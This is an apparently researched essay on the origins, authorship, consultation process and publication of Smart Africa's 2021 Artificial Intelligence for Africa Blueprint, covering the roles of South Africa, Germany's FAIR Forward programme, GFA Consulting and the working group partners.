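# How Smart Africa's 2021 Blueprint on Artificial Intelligence for Africa was written, consulted on and received

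## Where the mandate for the Blueprint came from

The *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (2021) is a guide for African governments preparing national strategies on artificial intelligence (AI). Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that aims to create a single digital market for the continent, published it from Kigali, Rwanda. South Africa led the project within the alliance, Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development (BMZ) supported it, and Sedola, Pescino and Greene of the firm GFA Consulting wrote the text. Few African countries had an AI strategy at the time. The Blueprint names Mauritius as one of the first to adopt one and lists six others at various stages of preparation.

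The Blueprint offers governments a framework to adapt, because its writers thought no single AI policy would suit countries on such different paths. The framework has five pillars: human capital, "from lab to market" (turning research into products), networking, infrastructure and regulation. A chapter on governance and ethics follows, then use cases in agriculture, education, health, financial services, energy and transport, and climate. The Blueprint's roadmap for the continent proposes that states shape policy jointly, share data and build common computing infrastructure.

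Accounts differ on who asked for the Blueprint. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, linked it to his year as chair of the African Union (AU), while the head of Smart Africa's secretariat linked it to South Africa's role in the alliance. Germany had just started its own programme, whose aims included shaping AI policy in developing countries.

### Smart Africa and its champion countries

Smart Africa began at the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali in October 2013, where seven heads of state adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto and pledged to lead on development through information and communications technology. The International Social Security Association lists their countries as Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso. The African Union (AU)'s heads of state endorsed the summit's key outcomes in January 2014. The African Telecommunication Union's *Draft New Resolution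 on Implementation of Smart Africa Manifesto* (2014) reproduces the wording of their decision. The alliance's board first met that June in Malabo, on the last day of an AU summit, according to Paul Kagame's website (2014). Kagame, the president of Rwanda, hosted the meeting and was still chairing the board in 2025.

Smart Africa had 32 member states in May 2022, according to the Broadband Commission's *Smart Africa's Initiatives Towards Making Broadband Affordable in Africa*. This is the count nearest to the Blueprint's date. By July 2026 it had 42, according to GIZ's *Accelerating Africa's digital economy*.

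Smart Africa is separate from the AU. The AU is the continent's general political organisation, and its assembly of heads of state makes its decisions. Smart Africa includes only the states that chose to join, along with private companies. In an interview for the Global Economic Governance Programme, *Marc-André Loko*, Loko, who is from Benin, described Smart Africa as more reactive than the AU, which "tends to be more bureaucratic".

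A Smart Africa publication is not African Union policy unless the AU adopts it, but the two organisations are easy to confuse because AU officials help govern Smart Africa. The AU's notice *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018) describes a two-day meeting at AU headquarters in Addis Ababa, where the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy co-chaired Smart Africa's steering committee. South Africa attended, along with seven other states and companies such as Microsoft and Intel. According to a press release on allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), an AU commissioner also sits on the alliance's board, with the heads of state and the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union.

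Smart Africa divides its work into flagship projects, and each member country leads one as its champion. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times gave examples in its report on the board's ninth meeting: Rwanda led smart and sustainable cities, Kenya the digital economy, Guinea cross-border connectivity, Mali entrepreneurship and youth employment, Angola high-tech parks, and South Sudan digital literacy. The system resembles the African Union's Presidential Infrastructure Champion Initiative, in which heads of state sponsor infrastructure projects. In its 2018 notice, the AU described Smart Africa as an initiative within that framework.

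The board expected to launch several documents at the same ninth meeting, including blueprints on smart villages, digital identity and start-ups. Blueprints were thus an ordinary product of the alliance, and a country that took on AI as its flagship could expect to end up with one regardless of what its president said elsewhere.

### South Africa's flagship

South Africa's flagship project was titled "4th Industrial Revolution: innovation and artificial intelligence". The "fourth industrial revolution" is a label, popular at the World Economic Forum, for the spread of AI, robotics and other digital technologies through the economy. The Blueprint states that South Africa had committed to champion it as part of this project. In his foreword, Lacina Koné, the director general of the Smart Africa secretariat, also names South Africa as champion. He describes the Blueprint as the product of a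 collaboration between South Africa, the secretariat and GIZ, the German federal enterprise that carries out development projects for BMZ and other clients.

No public source gives the date on which South Africa took on the AI flagship, and the available evidence is indirect. In January 2019 Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, then the communications minister, wrote an article called *Industry 4.0* ahead of that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. *Industry 4.0* discusses jobs, skills and industrial policy at length but mentions Smart Africa only for its One Africa Network, a plan to connect people who were still offline. It mentions AI once, as a subject at a telecoms conference in Durban. South Africa may not have had the AI flagship yet, or Ndabeni-Abrahams may have left it out of a short article.

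The political interest is much better documented. In July 2019 Ramaphosa promised that South Africa would lead and drive the fourth industrial revolution rather than just adopt it, according to Engineering News' *Ramaphosa throws weight behind 4IR as South Africa's growth accelerator*. His Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution had the task of proposing an overarching national strategy and recommending what different institutions and sectors should do, according to the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services' *2019/20 Annual Report* (2020). The commission released a diagnostic report and then a country report, and Sedola and colleagues cite its work and its "human-centric" approach. A continental AI project, also presented as part of the fourth industrial revolution, extended the government's existing domestic work.

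### The German programme

BMZ launched "FAIR Forward – Artificial Intelligence for All" in Berlin in November 2019 at the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly UN meeting on internet policy. GIZ ran the programme, which the organisers planned to last three years. BMZ hosted the launch with UN Global Pulse, the UN secretary-general's initiative on big data and AI, and 110 people attended in person, according to the forum's session record.

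The organisers put three policy questions to the speakers, about international cooperation and peer learning on ethical AI, ways to promote technical expertise and open training data for local AI development, and how policy frameworks could ensure responsible use. Data took up much of the session. A speaker from Rwanda showed how open data in African languages could support voice services, and participants debated which languages to choose. The organisers argued that many countries needed to update their existing policy frameworks. The session's recommendations included a warning that new regulation must fit the local context and that countries should not simply copy it from elsewhere. The Blueprint later took the same position and declined to propose one policy for all of Africa.

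The record of the launch contains no reference to Smart Africa or a continental guide, so it does not show when Germany and the alliance began to work together. Their partnership continued after the Blueprint. BMZ commissioned GIZ to run a project with Smart Africa from June 2024 to May 2027, according to GIZ's *Smart Africa* (2025).

By 2021, the aims of FAIR Forward and Smart Africa were similar. In his foreword, Koné lists four outcomes that the collaboration was meant to serve: strong and ethical AI policies, African expertise and solutions, an environment for open data, and investment to make AI ready for the market. The first three match FAIR Forward's aims at its launch, but the investment goal has no clear counterpart there. This overlap meant that BMZ could support Smart Africa's flagship within its own programme. It doesn't show that Germany wrote the mandate, because ethical policy,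 local skills and open data were common themes in AI-for-development work. The Internet Governance Forum record lists related initiatives by Swedish, Canadian and UN bodies.

### The African Union's own track

The AU was meanwhile preparing something similar. In 2019 its communications ministers adopted the Sharm El Sheikh Declaration, agreeing to set up a working group on AI. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, who followed Ndabeni-Abrahams as South Africa's communications minister, later summarised the group's tasks at a ministers' forum in Namibia, in *Artificial intelligence regulation while encouraging innovation*. They were to develop a common African stance on AI, a framework for building AI skills across the continent, and a think-tank to assess and recommend joint projects. The group was to build on existing initiatives and work with African institutions.

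The AU working group held its first session in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. Its members discussed Egypt's proposals for an African AI strategy and a unified African position, according to DataGuidance's *AU AI Working Group holds first session*. They also considered supporting tools such as an AI observatory and a readiness indicator, and compared approaches in Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt. DataGuidance does not list South Africa among the countries compared. Egypt, the country behind the AU's strategy, chaired the AU at the time, and South Africa, the country behind Smart Africa's Blueprint, took over two months later.

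The Blueprint mentions the AU effort in a single sentence, noting that the AU working group was "also developing a unified continental strategy and vision on AI". In its next section, the Blueprint justifies itself by the need for a common African position, which is very nearly what the AU's ministers had already asked their working group to produce. Neither passage explains how the two efforts should fit together.

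### What Ramaphosa asked for in 2020

Cyril Ramaphosa took over as AU chair in Addis Ababa on 9 February 2020. His speech, *Acceptance Statement by South African President H.E Cyril Ramaphosa* (Ramaphosa, 2020), was mostly about the continental free trade area, the economic inclusion of women, and peace and security. It mentioned AI once, at the end of a short passage on the fourth industrial revolution. He argued that Africa's young people were digital natives and that the continent needed a skills revolution. To bring this about, he said, "we should look to establish an Africa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Forum", which would include the diaspora. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported the call that week in almost the same words.

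He did not mention a blueprint, a common policy, Smart Africa or the AU working group, which had met in Cairo two months earlier.

Ramaphosa gave a firmer version in his foreword to the Blueprint, where he recalls announcing that "an AI Forum must be established within the AU" so that members could handle discussion and plans on AI "in uniformity". He did call for a forum, but he had suggested it rather than required it, and his proposal was about skills, not coordinated planning. The foreword then moves from the forum to the Blueprint without saying how one led to the other. It never names Smart Africa, and someone who read only the foreword could take the Blueprint for an AU product. A page later, Koné names the AU as one of the partners that shared their insight and as the owner of Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan.

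Ntshavheni went further in Namibia. She said Ramaphosa had called at the 2020 AU summit for "a unified African regional AI approach that will serve as a Blueprint", and that South Africa, Smart Africa and others had drafted the document "as a result". The acceptance speech doesn't support this. Ramaphosa may have said something similar in another session, but the idea of a unified approach is much closer to the Sharm El Sheikh Declaration, which she had described a few minutes earlier. On another occasion she told ITWeb that South Africa had completed the Blueprint "through the Smart Africa Alliance", and the quoted remark doesn't mention the AU.

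Later writers have repeated the merged version. In a case study on South Africa, the International Science Council (2025) credited the country with a key part in developing the Blueprint "during its African Union Presidency", as part of the Smart Africa initiative. South Africa did hold both the AU chair and the champion role, and at least some of the work was done in 2020. But the wording leaves out that the AU chair gave South Africa no authority over a Smart Africa project, and that the champion role did not depend on the chair.

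The flagship is the better-supported source of the mandate. Koné and the Blueprint both name it, and it fits the way Smart Africa normally worked. The Blueprint's footnotes also support this explanation. They give access dates of 24 February 2020 for a study on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals and 26 February for a report on venture capital in Africa. Unless these references were copied from an older paper, somebody was collecting material for the Blueprint within about two weeks of the speech. That is very little time to turn one sentence about a forum into a project with a champion country, a German sponsor and a consulting firm. More likely, the project was already planned when Ramaphosa spoke, and the link to his AU chairmanship came afterwards. A dated board decision or the consultants' terms of reference would settle the question, but neither has been found.

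## Who wrote, edited and supported the text

The Blueprint credits three writers and eight editors on its fourth page. The writers are all listed under GFA Consulting. The editors came from the South African government, the University of Johannesburg, GIZ and the Smart Africa secretariat.

| Institution | Credit | People |
|---|---|---|
| GFA Consulting | Writers | Stefano Sedola, Andrea Junior Pescino, Tira Greene |
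| South African government | Editor | Alfred Mashishi, chief director for forecasting and modelling |
| University of Johannesburg | Editors | Tshilidzi Marwala, vice-chancellor; Babu Paul, director of the Institute for Intelligent Systems; Wesley Doorsamy, associate professor at the institute |
| GIZ (FAIR Forward) | Editors | Kim Schulte, regional focal point for Africa; Philipp Olbrich, adviser |
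| Smart Africa secretariat | Editors | Ralph Oyini Mbouna, head of digital transformation, innovation and services; Olivier Gakwaya, project manager for emerging technologies |

Neither of the two forewords mentions GFA Consulting.

### The consultants

"GFA Consulting" is probably GFA Consulting Group, a Hamburg firm that carries out development projects and describes itself as an established service provider for GIZ and KfW, Germany's state development bank. The Blueprint gives only the short name, and no other source found so far links the three writers to the Hamburg firm.

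The Hamburg firm GFA Consulting Group worked for the German programme FAIR Forward after the Blueprint came out. GFA's *Broad-based artificial intelligence capacity building* describes a contract in Kenya from 2022 to 2024, worth 172,340 euros, under which the firm helped design and teach AI courses for policymakers, entrepreneurs and staff of non-governmental organisations.

No contract, tender or terms of reference for the Blueprint has been found, so it is unclear who hired GFA, what the firm earned and what instructions it had. Two other jobs show how the same partners sought consultants. In August 2022 the Smart Africa secretariat advertised for a firm to write a blueprint on data governance, again with support from BMZ and GIZ. Smart Africa's *Terms of Reference* (2022) offered US$100,000 for five months' work by a team of at least four. For the other job, GIZ's South Africa office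 was the one hiring. Its *Call for Proposals 83451508* invited firms to bid to develop a measure of the country's readiness for AI together with FAIR Forward. The Blueprint's credits are consistent with either Smart Africa or GIZ having hired GFA.

The 2022 terms are also the best available guide to how the work on such a project is divided. The consultants were primarily responsible for drafting. A working group, chaired by the lead country (Ghana in that case), gave strategic guidance and was to meet with the consultants about every two weeks. The consultants had to present interim drafts at workshops, collect comments and revise, and they could publish nothing until the working group had validated it. If GFA worked on similar terms in 2020, it wrote most of the text but needed a working group's approval to publish any of it. This is a guess, since Smart Africa may have changed its procedures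 between 2020 and 2022.

### The editors

"Edited by" most likely means "reviewed and approved by" here. A vice-chancellor does not usually proofread, and the published text has mistakes that a proofreader would have caught. The editors also look like representatives, with at least one from each institution that had a stake in the project.

Mashishi is the only government official on the list. The credits give his title and country but not his department. The University of Johannesburg supplied three editors, more than any other institution, and brought expertise in AI research. Marwala also connected it to domestic policy, as deputy chair of the presidential commission on the fourth industrial revolution, whose report the Blueprint cites. Sedola and colleagues mention African universities with programmes dedicated to AI but name only the University of Johannesburg. That may be because its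 editors read the drafts, although the university would have been a reasonable example anyway.

Gakwaya is the only editor whose work may have left traces in the PDF. His name appears about thirty times as stray text, unconnected to the sentences around it. Ten of these are on the page that introduces AI, and the last is on page 33 of 68. They are probably remnants of his comments or corrections. If so, at least one editor went through the first half of the text closely after the designers had laid it out. Gakwaya remained involved in continental AI policy, and the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) lists him in its acknowledgments.

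The credits can't show who controlled the content. An editor may have dictated a section that a consultant then wrote up, or may have approved a chapter without reading it. Drafts with comments or minutes of the review meetings would help, but none are public. At least one catalogue would lead readers to mistake editors for the authors. The online library uKESA's record of Smart Africa's *Artificial Intelligence for Africa* (2021) names two people, Mashishi and Marwala, who were among the South African editors, and lists GFA Consulting only among the organisations.

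### German support

According to the credits, BMZ gave "valuable support" and GIZ collaborated. The only German contribution the document records in any detail is the time of two FAIR Forward staff, Schulte and Olbrich. BMZ may well have paid for the consultants too, but no public source confirms this or gives an amount.

GIZ and Smart Africa had probably worked together before the drafting began. In April 2025 GIZ wrote that it had collaborated with the secretariat for six years, which puts the start in about 2019, the year BMZ launched FAIR Forward. GIZ also counted more than 20 joint products, some on AI.

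GIZ said openly in that account that the partnership lets Germany contribute directly to digital policy frameworks across 40 member states and promote values such as human rights and data protection in global debates. GIZ wrote this four years after the Blueprint, to explain a different project, so it is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2020. But shaping policy was already one of FAIR Forward's stated aims, so its two editors probably considered the substance of the text as well as the grammar.

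The Blueprint contains a small sign that donors took part in the discussions. It describes the Smart Africa working group twice, in nearly the same words. The first chapter lists experts from member states, companies, international organisations, "donors", academia and start-ups, but the executive summary leaves out donors. The omission may be deliberate, or the summary may follow a different draft. In its conclusions, the Blueprint also advises governments to work with donors on AI, and gives GIZ as an example.

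FAIR Forward has since claimed a larger share of the credit. Its undated web page *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation* lists among the programme's achievements developing ethical AI strategies and frameworks in several countries, "as well as with Smart Africa in 34 countries". The alliance had 32 members in 2022, so 34 looks like a later membership count, not the number of governments that used the Blueprint. FAIR Forward's *Replication part (3)* (2026), a list of handbooks with Olbrich among its authors, describes the Blueprint more carefully, as a Smart Africa publication, and marks its recommendations "as of 2021".

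### BMZ's account of a South African lead

In a May 2022 fact sheet on FAIR Forward, BMZ wrote that Smart Africa had "formulated" the Blueprint with the programme's support and "under the leadership of the South African Government". It said that member countries, civil society and the private sector had taken part. The fact sheet does not mention any consultants.

This is compatible with the credits if leadership means political direction, since a government can choose the subject, chair the meetings and approve the drafts while a firm does the writing. Smart Africa gave Ghana much the same role in the data governance project. South Africa was the champion of the AI flagship, and its president wrote the first foreword. Four of the eight editors worked for its government or one of its universities, and no other member state had an editor.

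There is less evidence that South Africa led the work day to day. Only one editor represented the government, and in the first chapter Smart Africa, not South Africa, "leads" the working group. No public record shows that South African officials set the outline or instructed GFA. The claim that Smart Africa formulated the text is true only in the loose sense that an organisation is the author of whatever it publishes. BMZ also had a reason to emphasise its partners' role, since development agencies generally want partner governments to own the results.

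The fact sheet is less accurate about the content. BMZ called the Blueprint a recommendation for "a pan-African regulatory framework for AI". Regulation is one of its five pillars, and the governance chapter advises governments to pass new rules only where the market or "soft law", such as codes of conduct and technical standards, can't deal with a problem. Most of the document is about skills, research, data and infrastructure.

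### When the writers worked

The Blueprint's sources allow a rough estimate of when the writers worked. This is inference, because no dated draft is public.

The earliest signs are the two footnotes with access dates in February 2020. They are the only footnotes that give the word "online", the web address and the date in square brackets. Most of the others give a bare web address, or put the year before the author's name. The two may come from an older paper that the writers reused. In the data governance project, Smart Africa asked the consultants to review an "existing draft concept note", and the AI project may have begun with something similar. In that case, somebody started to collect material in February, and GFA could have joined months later.

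Other passages are clearly from later in 2020. A map of national AI strategies is dated "as of January 2020", but according to the sentence introducing it, several African countries have started strategies since then. The chapter on national strategies refers to "the current pandemic situation" and cites the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that began work in June 2020.

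The health section, at least, seems to date from late 2020 or early 2021. It cites a Fortune article about DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the article's web address contains the latest date in the footnotes, 30 November 2020. The article supports a sentence on how AI was shortening the time needed "to find a vaccine" against Covid-19. Mass vaccination began in several countries that December, so a writer working much later would probably have worded the sentence differently. Several footnotes have no date, so the editors may have kept making changes well into 2021.

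### Unfinished passages

Nobody seems to have read the finished document all the way through. The clearest sign is a footnote about South African worries over automation, which cites a presentation by Rachel Adams, then chair of South Africa's advisory group on a national AI strategy, to "Country X's National Expert Task Force" on the fourth industrial revolution. "Country X" is a placeholder that no one replaced. It probably stands for Uganda, where the Blueprint later lists a "National Expert Task Force".

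Some of the slips are cosmetic and could be the designer's. The footnotes jump from 1 to 6, and the sixth of eight conclusions is headed "Recommendation 6". Ramaphosa's foreword describes AI as reaching "a tipping turning point", where an editor presumably meant to keep only one of the two words. A box on the Sustainable Development Goals starts with "The study finds" before the text has introduced any study, and the study's title is in a footnote.

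Other inconsistencies in the content suggest that several people worked on different versions. The first chapter gives the number of African countries preparing strategies, besides Mauritius, as six, but describes efforts in seven. According to the executive summary, chapter 2 concludes that flexibility should be a core pillar of an African AI strategy. Chapter 2 contains no such conclusion, only a remark that a strategy is never complete and needs revision. The executive summary and the passages on regulation read like a legal memo, with phrases such as "interplays with a multiplicity of factors", while the chapter on use cases is plainer and in places reads like a translation. This variation isn't surprising with three writers and eight editors, and it isn't a reliable guide to who wrote which chapter.

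A more important mismatch concerns what the working group advised. The roadmap chapter begins with two "strategic levers" that the group identified for the continent, which are shaping policies jointly and creating a shared space for data. But the chapter also has a third part of equal rank, on computing infrastructure, which proposes a pan-African cloud built on national systems. The executive summary and the conclusions both count three areas. The list of levers may just be missing a bullet point. But if the writers or editors added the cloud proposal after the group had settled its levers, one of the most expensive ideas in the Blueprint did not come from the working group.

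## The working group and what its members contributed

No membership list for the Smart Africa working group is public. The closest substitute is a paragraph under the Blueprint's credits that thanks "the following members who contributed" and names two states, Rwanda and Uganda, and thirteen organisations. Koné repeats the names in his foreword, but he calls them partners, adds South Africa and GIZ, and thanks them all for sharing their insight. Most of those named probably sat on the working group, but some may only have commented on a draft or answered the consultants' questions. Other people may have attended without being named.

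### Who took part

| Organisation | Type | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Intergovernmental | The union of African states |
| NEPAD (New Partnership for Africa's Development) | Intergovernmental | The AU's development programme |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Intergovernmental | The UN agency for telecommunications |
| World Bank | Intergovernmental | A lender to governments for development |
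| UN Global Pulse | Intergovernmental | A UN data and AI initiative |
| Intel | Company | A maker of computer chips |
| Microsoft | Company | A software and cloud computing firm |
| Syniverse | Company | A firm that connects mobile operators' networks |
| GSMA | Industry association | The trade body of mobile network operators |
| IEEE | Professional association | An engineers' association that writes technical standards |
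| Carnegie Mellon University | University | An American university with a campus in Kigali |
| World Wide Web Foundation | Non-profit | A campaigner for an open and affordable web |
| Alliance4AI | Non-profit | A promoter of AI in Africa |

All three companies and the university on the list are American. No African company is listed, although the working group was supposed to include entrepreneurs, and the only African academics credited are the three editors from Johannesburg. In their chapter on ethics, Sedola and colleagues point out that Europeans and Americans dominate the world's advisory boards on AI ethics and call for more African participation, but Africans are also underrepresented, to a lesser degree, in the Blueprint's own list of contributors.

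Civil society was also thinly represented. Only the World Wide Web Foundation and Alliance4AI could count as civil society, and neither is a trade union, a consumer group or an African digital rights organisation. The Blueprint's two descriptions of the group don't mention civil society. A later passage does, describing a "regional working group" in which policymakers exchange lessons on national AI strategies with industry, civil society and academia. This may be the same group described differently, or a second one that Smart Africa set up afterwards. BMZ's claim that civil society took part in the Blueprint is based either on one of these two readings or on the two non-profits.

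Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda are the only states named in the credits, out of an alliance of about 30 members. All three were also partner countries of FAIR Forward, whose 2022 fact sheet lists them alongside Ghana, India and Kenya. This is probably not a coincidence. The executive summary credits Smart Africa alone with creating the working group, but according to the notice for *Leveraging AI to address climate change challenges in Africa*, a session at the alliance's own Transform Africa Summit, the Smart Africa secretariat created it "together with FAIR Forward". The programme's staff would have had contacts in Rwanda and Uganda. There are other possible reasons for those two countries' inclusion, since Rwanda hosts the secretariat and both had started work on their own AI policies. The credits also omit Ghana and Kenya, although both were FAIR Forward partners.

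At least six of the thirteen organisations also already had ties to the founders. Microsoft and Intel had attended Smart Africa's steering committee in 2018, and UN Global Pulse had co-hosted the launch of FAIR Forward. Representatives of the AU and ITU co-chaired a later steering committee meeting in Kigali, where the agenda included the flagship projects, according to GSMA's *13th SteerCom of Smart Africa at the Transform Africa Summit, Kigali*. GSMA had already obtained its operators' consent to work with the alliance, and ITU (2024) traces its support for the Smart Africa Manifesto to a 2014 resolution. Inviting regular partners is a sensible way to assemble a group quickly, but it is less likely to bring in critics.

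The credits do not name these organisations' representatives, so readers cannot tell whether a company sent an engineer or a lobbyist. Later documents on African AI policy give more detail about the people involved. The acknowledgements in the African Union's 2024 strategy name individuals, many with their institutions. When Smart Africa announced its Africa AI Council in 2025, allAfrica published the members' names and positions. Microsoft's member was its head of government affairs for Africa. The council also included the founder of the AI company InstaDeep and a director from Masakhane, which works on African languages. The 2021 list had no members of this kind.

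### What the text credits to the group

Sedola and colleagues credit the working group with only two decisions. One was the choice of sectors in which AI could affect Africa the most: agriculture, education, health, financial services, and energy and transport. The list also has a sixth point, on government services, which may have been added later. Each of the first five is a sentence or so of promised improvements in a sector, while the sixth turns into a paragraph about jobs and foreign investment. The chapter on use cases has a section for each of the first five but none for government. It also has a section on climate change, which is not on the group's list.

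The Blueprint doesn't explain how the working group chose its five sectors. It lists no criteria, votes or rejected candidates, and it doesn't mention sectors such as mining and manufacturing. The case for agriculture is easy to make, since the use cases chapter puts the sector at over 65% of Africa's labour force and 32% of its output. The chapter gives no comparable figures for the other four.

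The group also chose the two strategic levers, joint policy and shared data, though its credit for them may cover only the headings. The text under each could have come from the group, GFA Consulting or the editors. On joint policy, the Blueprint points to the AU's convention on cyber security and personal data, which had 14 signatories, and suggests that countries benchmark their AI policies against each other. On shared data, it takes its objectives from the European Commission's plans for "data spaces" and proposes a series of conferences and workshops, ending in a document that would define training data for AI as a public asset. It also calls for tax breaks and "certificates of good character" for companies that share data.

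### Partners' work in the text

Several passages match the work of particular partners. This suggests that those partners influenced the text but doesn't prove that they proposed the passages, because the consultants could have found most of the material online. The evidence is stronger where a partner gets far more space than a comparable outsider, or where a passage fits the surrounding text so badly that it looks like a late insertion.

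IEEE passes both tests. The Blueprint's section introducing machine learning repeats IEEE's advice to avoid human-like language by writing that an AI system "improves in functionality" rather than that it "learns". This is an odd point for a policy guide to raise, and the Blueprint mostly ignores it. Its glossary still defines machine learning as the ability of computers to learn. But two pages later it describes a tool for reading X-rays that "improves functionality from a vast amount of X rays", where almost anyone would have written "learns from". Someone seems to have replaced the word in part of the text.

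IEEE's work appears in five sections. The section on soft law mentions that IEEE has more than thirty AI standards active or in development, and recommends its *Ethically Aligned Design* as a reference for ethical compliance. The same section has one sentence on the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. In the roadmap chapter, a sentence about IEEE's work on privacy sits inside a bullet point about technical capacity. The next proposal, for independent councils on AI ethics, follows the footnote number without a bullet or a space, an error that a late insertion could have caused.

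The comments may not have come through the working group, because IEEE already had another project with the secretariat. Sedola and colleagues write that IEEE "is collaborating" with Smart Africa and the African Organisation for Standardisation on a standards strategy for the fourth industrial revolution. That strategy is apparently IEEE SA's *Africa 4th Industrial Revolution Standardization Strategy (2021-2025)*, published on 15 April 2021, so either the sentence is older than that or nobody updated it. The text recommends IEEE's standards without mentioning that IEEE has an interest in governments adopting them.

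The influence of UN Global Pulse is most visible in the passages on "data philanthropy", the sharing of data by companies for public benefit. One of the Blueprint's eight conclusions is largely about this idea and gives UN Global Pulse and GSMA as examples of successful cooperation. The infrastructure chapter also cites UN Global Pulse for the view that governments should set up incentives for companies to share data. Most reports and statistics in the Blueprint have a footnote, but this view has none, so it may come from a comment rather than a publication. UN Global Pulse also had ties to Uganda, one of the states in the group. It had a lab in Kampala, which the UN set up under its resident coordinator in the country, according to *Pulse Lab Kampala* (2025), and it helped the communications ministry with an ethical framework for AI.

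Data philanthropy is voluntary. The Blueprint considers incentives, partnerships and common standards for private data, but never a legal duty to share it. This suits the mobile operators that GSMA represents, which hold some of the most useful data, such as records of how people move during an epidemic. It also suits governments that have neither the laws nor the staff to make companies share data, so it's hard to know whether GSMA had to argue for a voluntary approach.

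The most direct sign of GSMA's involvement is smaller. The section on networking recommends GSMA's online training, and a footnote links to its course on big data and AI for policymakers and regulators. GSMA is the trade body of an industry that those regulators oversee. The course may well be good, but a reader would want to know that its provider had helped with the guide.

Microsoft's projects appear in three sections on use cases:

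- In agriculture, an app in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh advised farmers when to sow. Microsoft developed it with the state government and a crop research institute, and the text credits it with a 30% higher average yield per hectare, without a source.
- In energy and transport, a study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC estimated that environmental uses of AI could affect sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by 1.3% and cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 3% by 2030.
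- In the section on climate change, Microsoft's AI for Earth programme offers technical resources, funds and grants.

The climate section is the most suggestive of the three. It is four short paragraphs long, about half of it concerns Microsoft's programme, and climate was not among the group's priorities. Still, a consultant who searched for well-known uses of AI could have produced much the same chapter. Microsoft publicised these projects widely, and the chapter includes many examples from companies that had no known part in the Blueprint. These include a teaching assistant at an American university that is supported by IBM's technology, Google's maps and its work on proteins, and a Chinese tutoring company, described in a paragraph that repeats the company's own claims about its efficiency.

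The source of the examples linked to GIZ is easier to infer, because two FAIR Forward staff edited the text. The use cases begin with a farmer in Rwanda who cannot read and gets advice by speaking to a computer in Kinyarwanda. The next is Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan start-up that collects open voice data in the language on a Mozilla Foundation platform. FAIR Forward was building open Kinyarwanda datasets with the same foundation and local partners, which GIZ has since described as pioneering work. The Blueprint presents the start-up purely as a local initiative. The section on education lists the atingi learning platform alongside the far better known Coursera and Khan Academy. FAIR Forward later published a course on atingi that it had developed with Makerere University in Uganda.

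NEPAD, Intel, Syniverse, Carnegie Mellon University, the World Wide Web Foundation and Alliance4AI are named only in the credits and Koné's foreword. They may have improved passages that don't mention them, or they may have done very little. NEPAD's agency, now the African Union Development Agency, later produced its own white paper and roadmap, according to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*.

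Membership doesn't explain the choice of countries either. Rwanda has several examples in the use cases, but so do Kenya and Nigeria, which aren't in the credits. The chapter on lessons from abroad cites Kenya's AI plans twice. No use case names Uganda, although one footnote cites Makerere researchers' dataset of diseased cassava roots.

### The consultation record

No meeting dates, attendance lists, workshop reports, survey results, drafts for comment or first-hand accounts from participants have been found, so it is unclear how often the group met.

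The missing drafts are the most serious gap. Without them, readers can see what a partner added but not what that partner persuaded the others to remove. If a company had objected to compulsory data sharing, or a government to a stronger passage on surveillance, the published text would not show it. The traces of IEEE and Microsoft in the text are therefore a poor measure of which partners mattered most.

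One of the Blueprint's six lessons for governments is headed "The process can be as important as the plan", but the paragraph below it is mostly about the benefits of Canada's AI strategy and contains little on process except that engaging stakeholders is essential. The Blueprint sets a higher standard in its ethics chapter, where it states that inclusion has to start with meaningful engagement and a participatory approach, and in its section on African strategies, where it praises Tunisia for letting members of its start-up scene help draft a law. By this standard, the published record of how the Blueprint was written is poor, although the process itself may have been better. Expert groups often keep their discussions private so that officials can speak freely, which is a reason to withhold minutes but not the number of meetings or who attended them.

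A smaller consultation from the same period published more information. On 29 September 2020, the United Nations University's institute in Macau (UNU Macau) held a meeting on responsible AI in Africa. The event notice, *What's Next for AI in Africa?*, listed it as a two-hour Zoom meeting and named the two moderators and the UN advisory body that would receive the results. *The Inaugural AI Expert Consultation Meeting Recap* (Lee, Gamundani and Stinckwich, 2020) reported that 37 researchers and technology entrepreneurs took part. In a poll, the participants ranked agriculture as the top priority, followed by healthcare and education.

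These are also the first three sectors on the Smart Africa group's list, with health and education swapped. The participants in the UNU Macau meeting also asked for local datasets, better infrastructure, more use of cloud computing and a start-up culture, all of which are in the Blueprint. The two groups may have shared members, but nobody can check without names. It is at least as likely that people who worked on AI in Africa in 2020 broadly agreed on these points, in which case we can infer little about the Smart Africa group's membership from its choice of sectors.

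The UNU Macau meeting was much easier to document because it was a single call among experts, with no government text to negotiate. Its organisers had a recap online sixteen days later, though the recap doesn't list the participants or give the number of votes in its prose.

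## Publication, launch and reception

Smart Africa probably released the Blueprint in November 2021. The document gives only the year and the place, Kigali. The exact date, 10 November, comes from the Blueprint's entry in the online library uKESA, which a uKESA librarian contributed without giving a source for the date.

Six days earlier, South Africa's communications minister, Ntshavheni, was still calling the text a draft, and told a forum of African communications ministers that the Blueprint "would be tabled at the AU soon". The government's transcript is undated, but Moyo (2021), in *Towards affordable, accessible and available internet in Southern Africa*, dates the forum to 4 November 2021. Ntshavheni may not have travelled to Namibia, because NBC Namibia's *Africa ICT Ministers Forum started in Windhoek* describes the event as "virtually held".

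If both dates are right, she most likely meant that the AU had not yet adopted the text, which could still be a draft for the AU after Smart Africa had finished it. Late rewriting is less likely, because the passages that can be dated all seem to be from early 2021 or before. The delay could also be due to layout, approval by the partners or a wait for the forewords, but no source gives a reason for it.

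The web address of BMZ's copy includes August 2022, which is almost certainly the upload date. FAIR Forward's 2026 list of handbooks links to three other files, on Indian voice data, data protection and satellite data, that are stored under the same month but have 2021 in their titles or file names. BMZ had already described the Blueprint in its May 2022 fact sheet.

Smart Africa labelled the document a first edition. No second edition has come to light.

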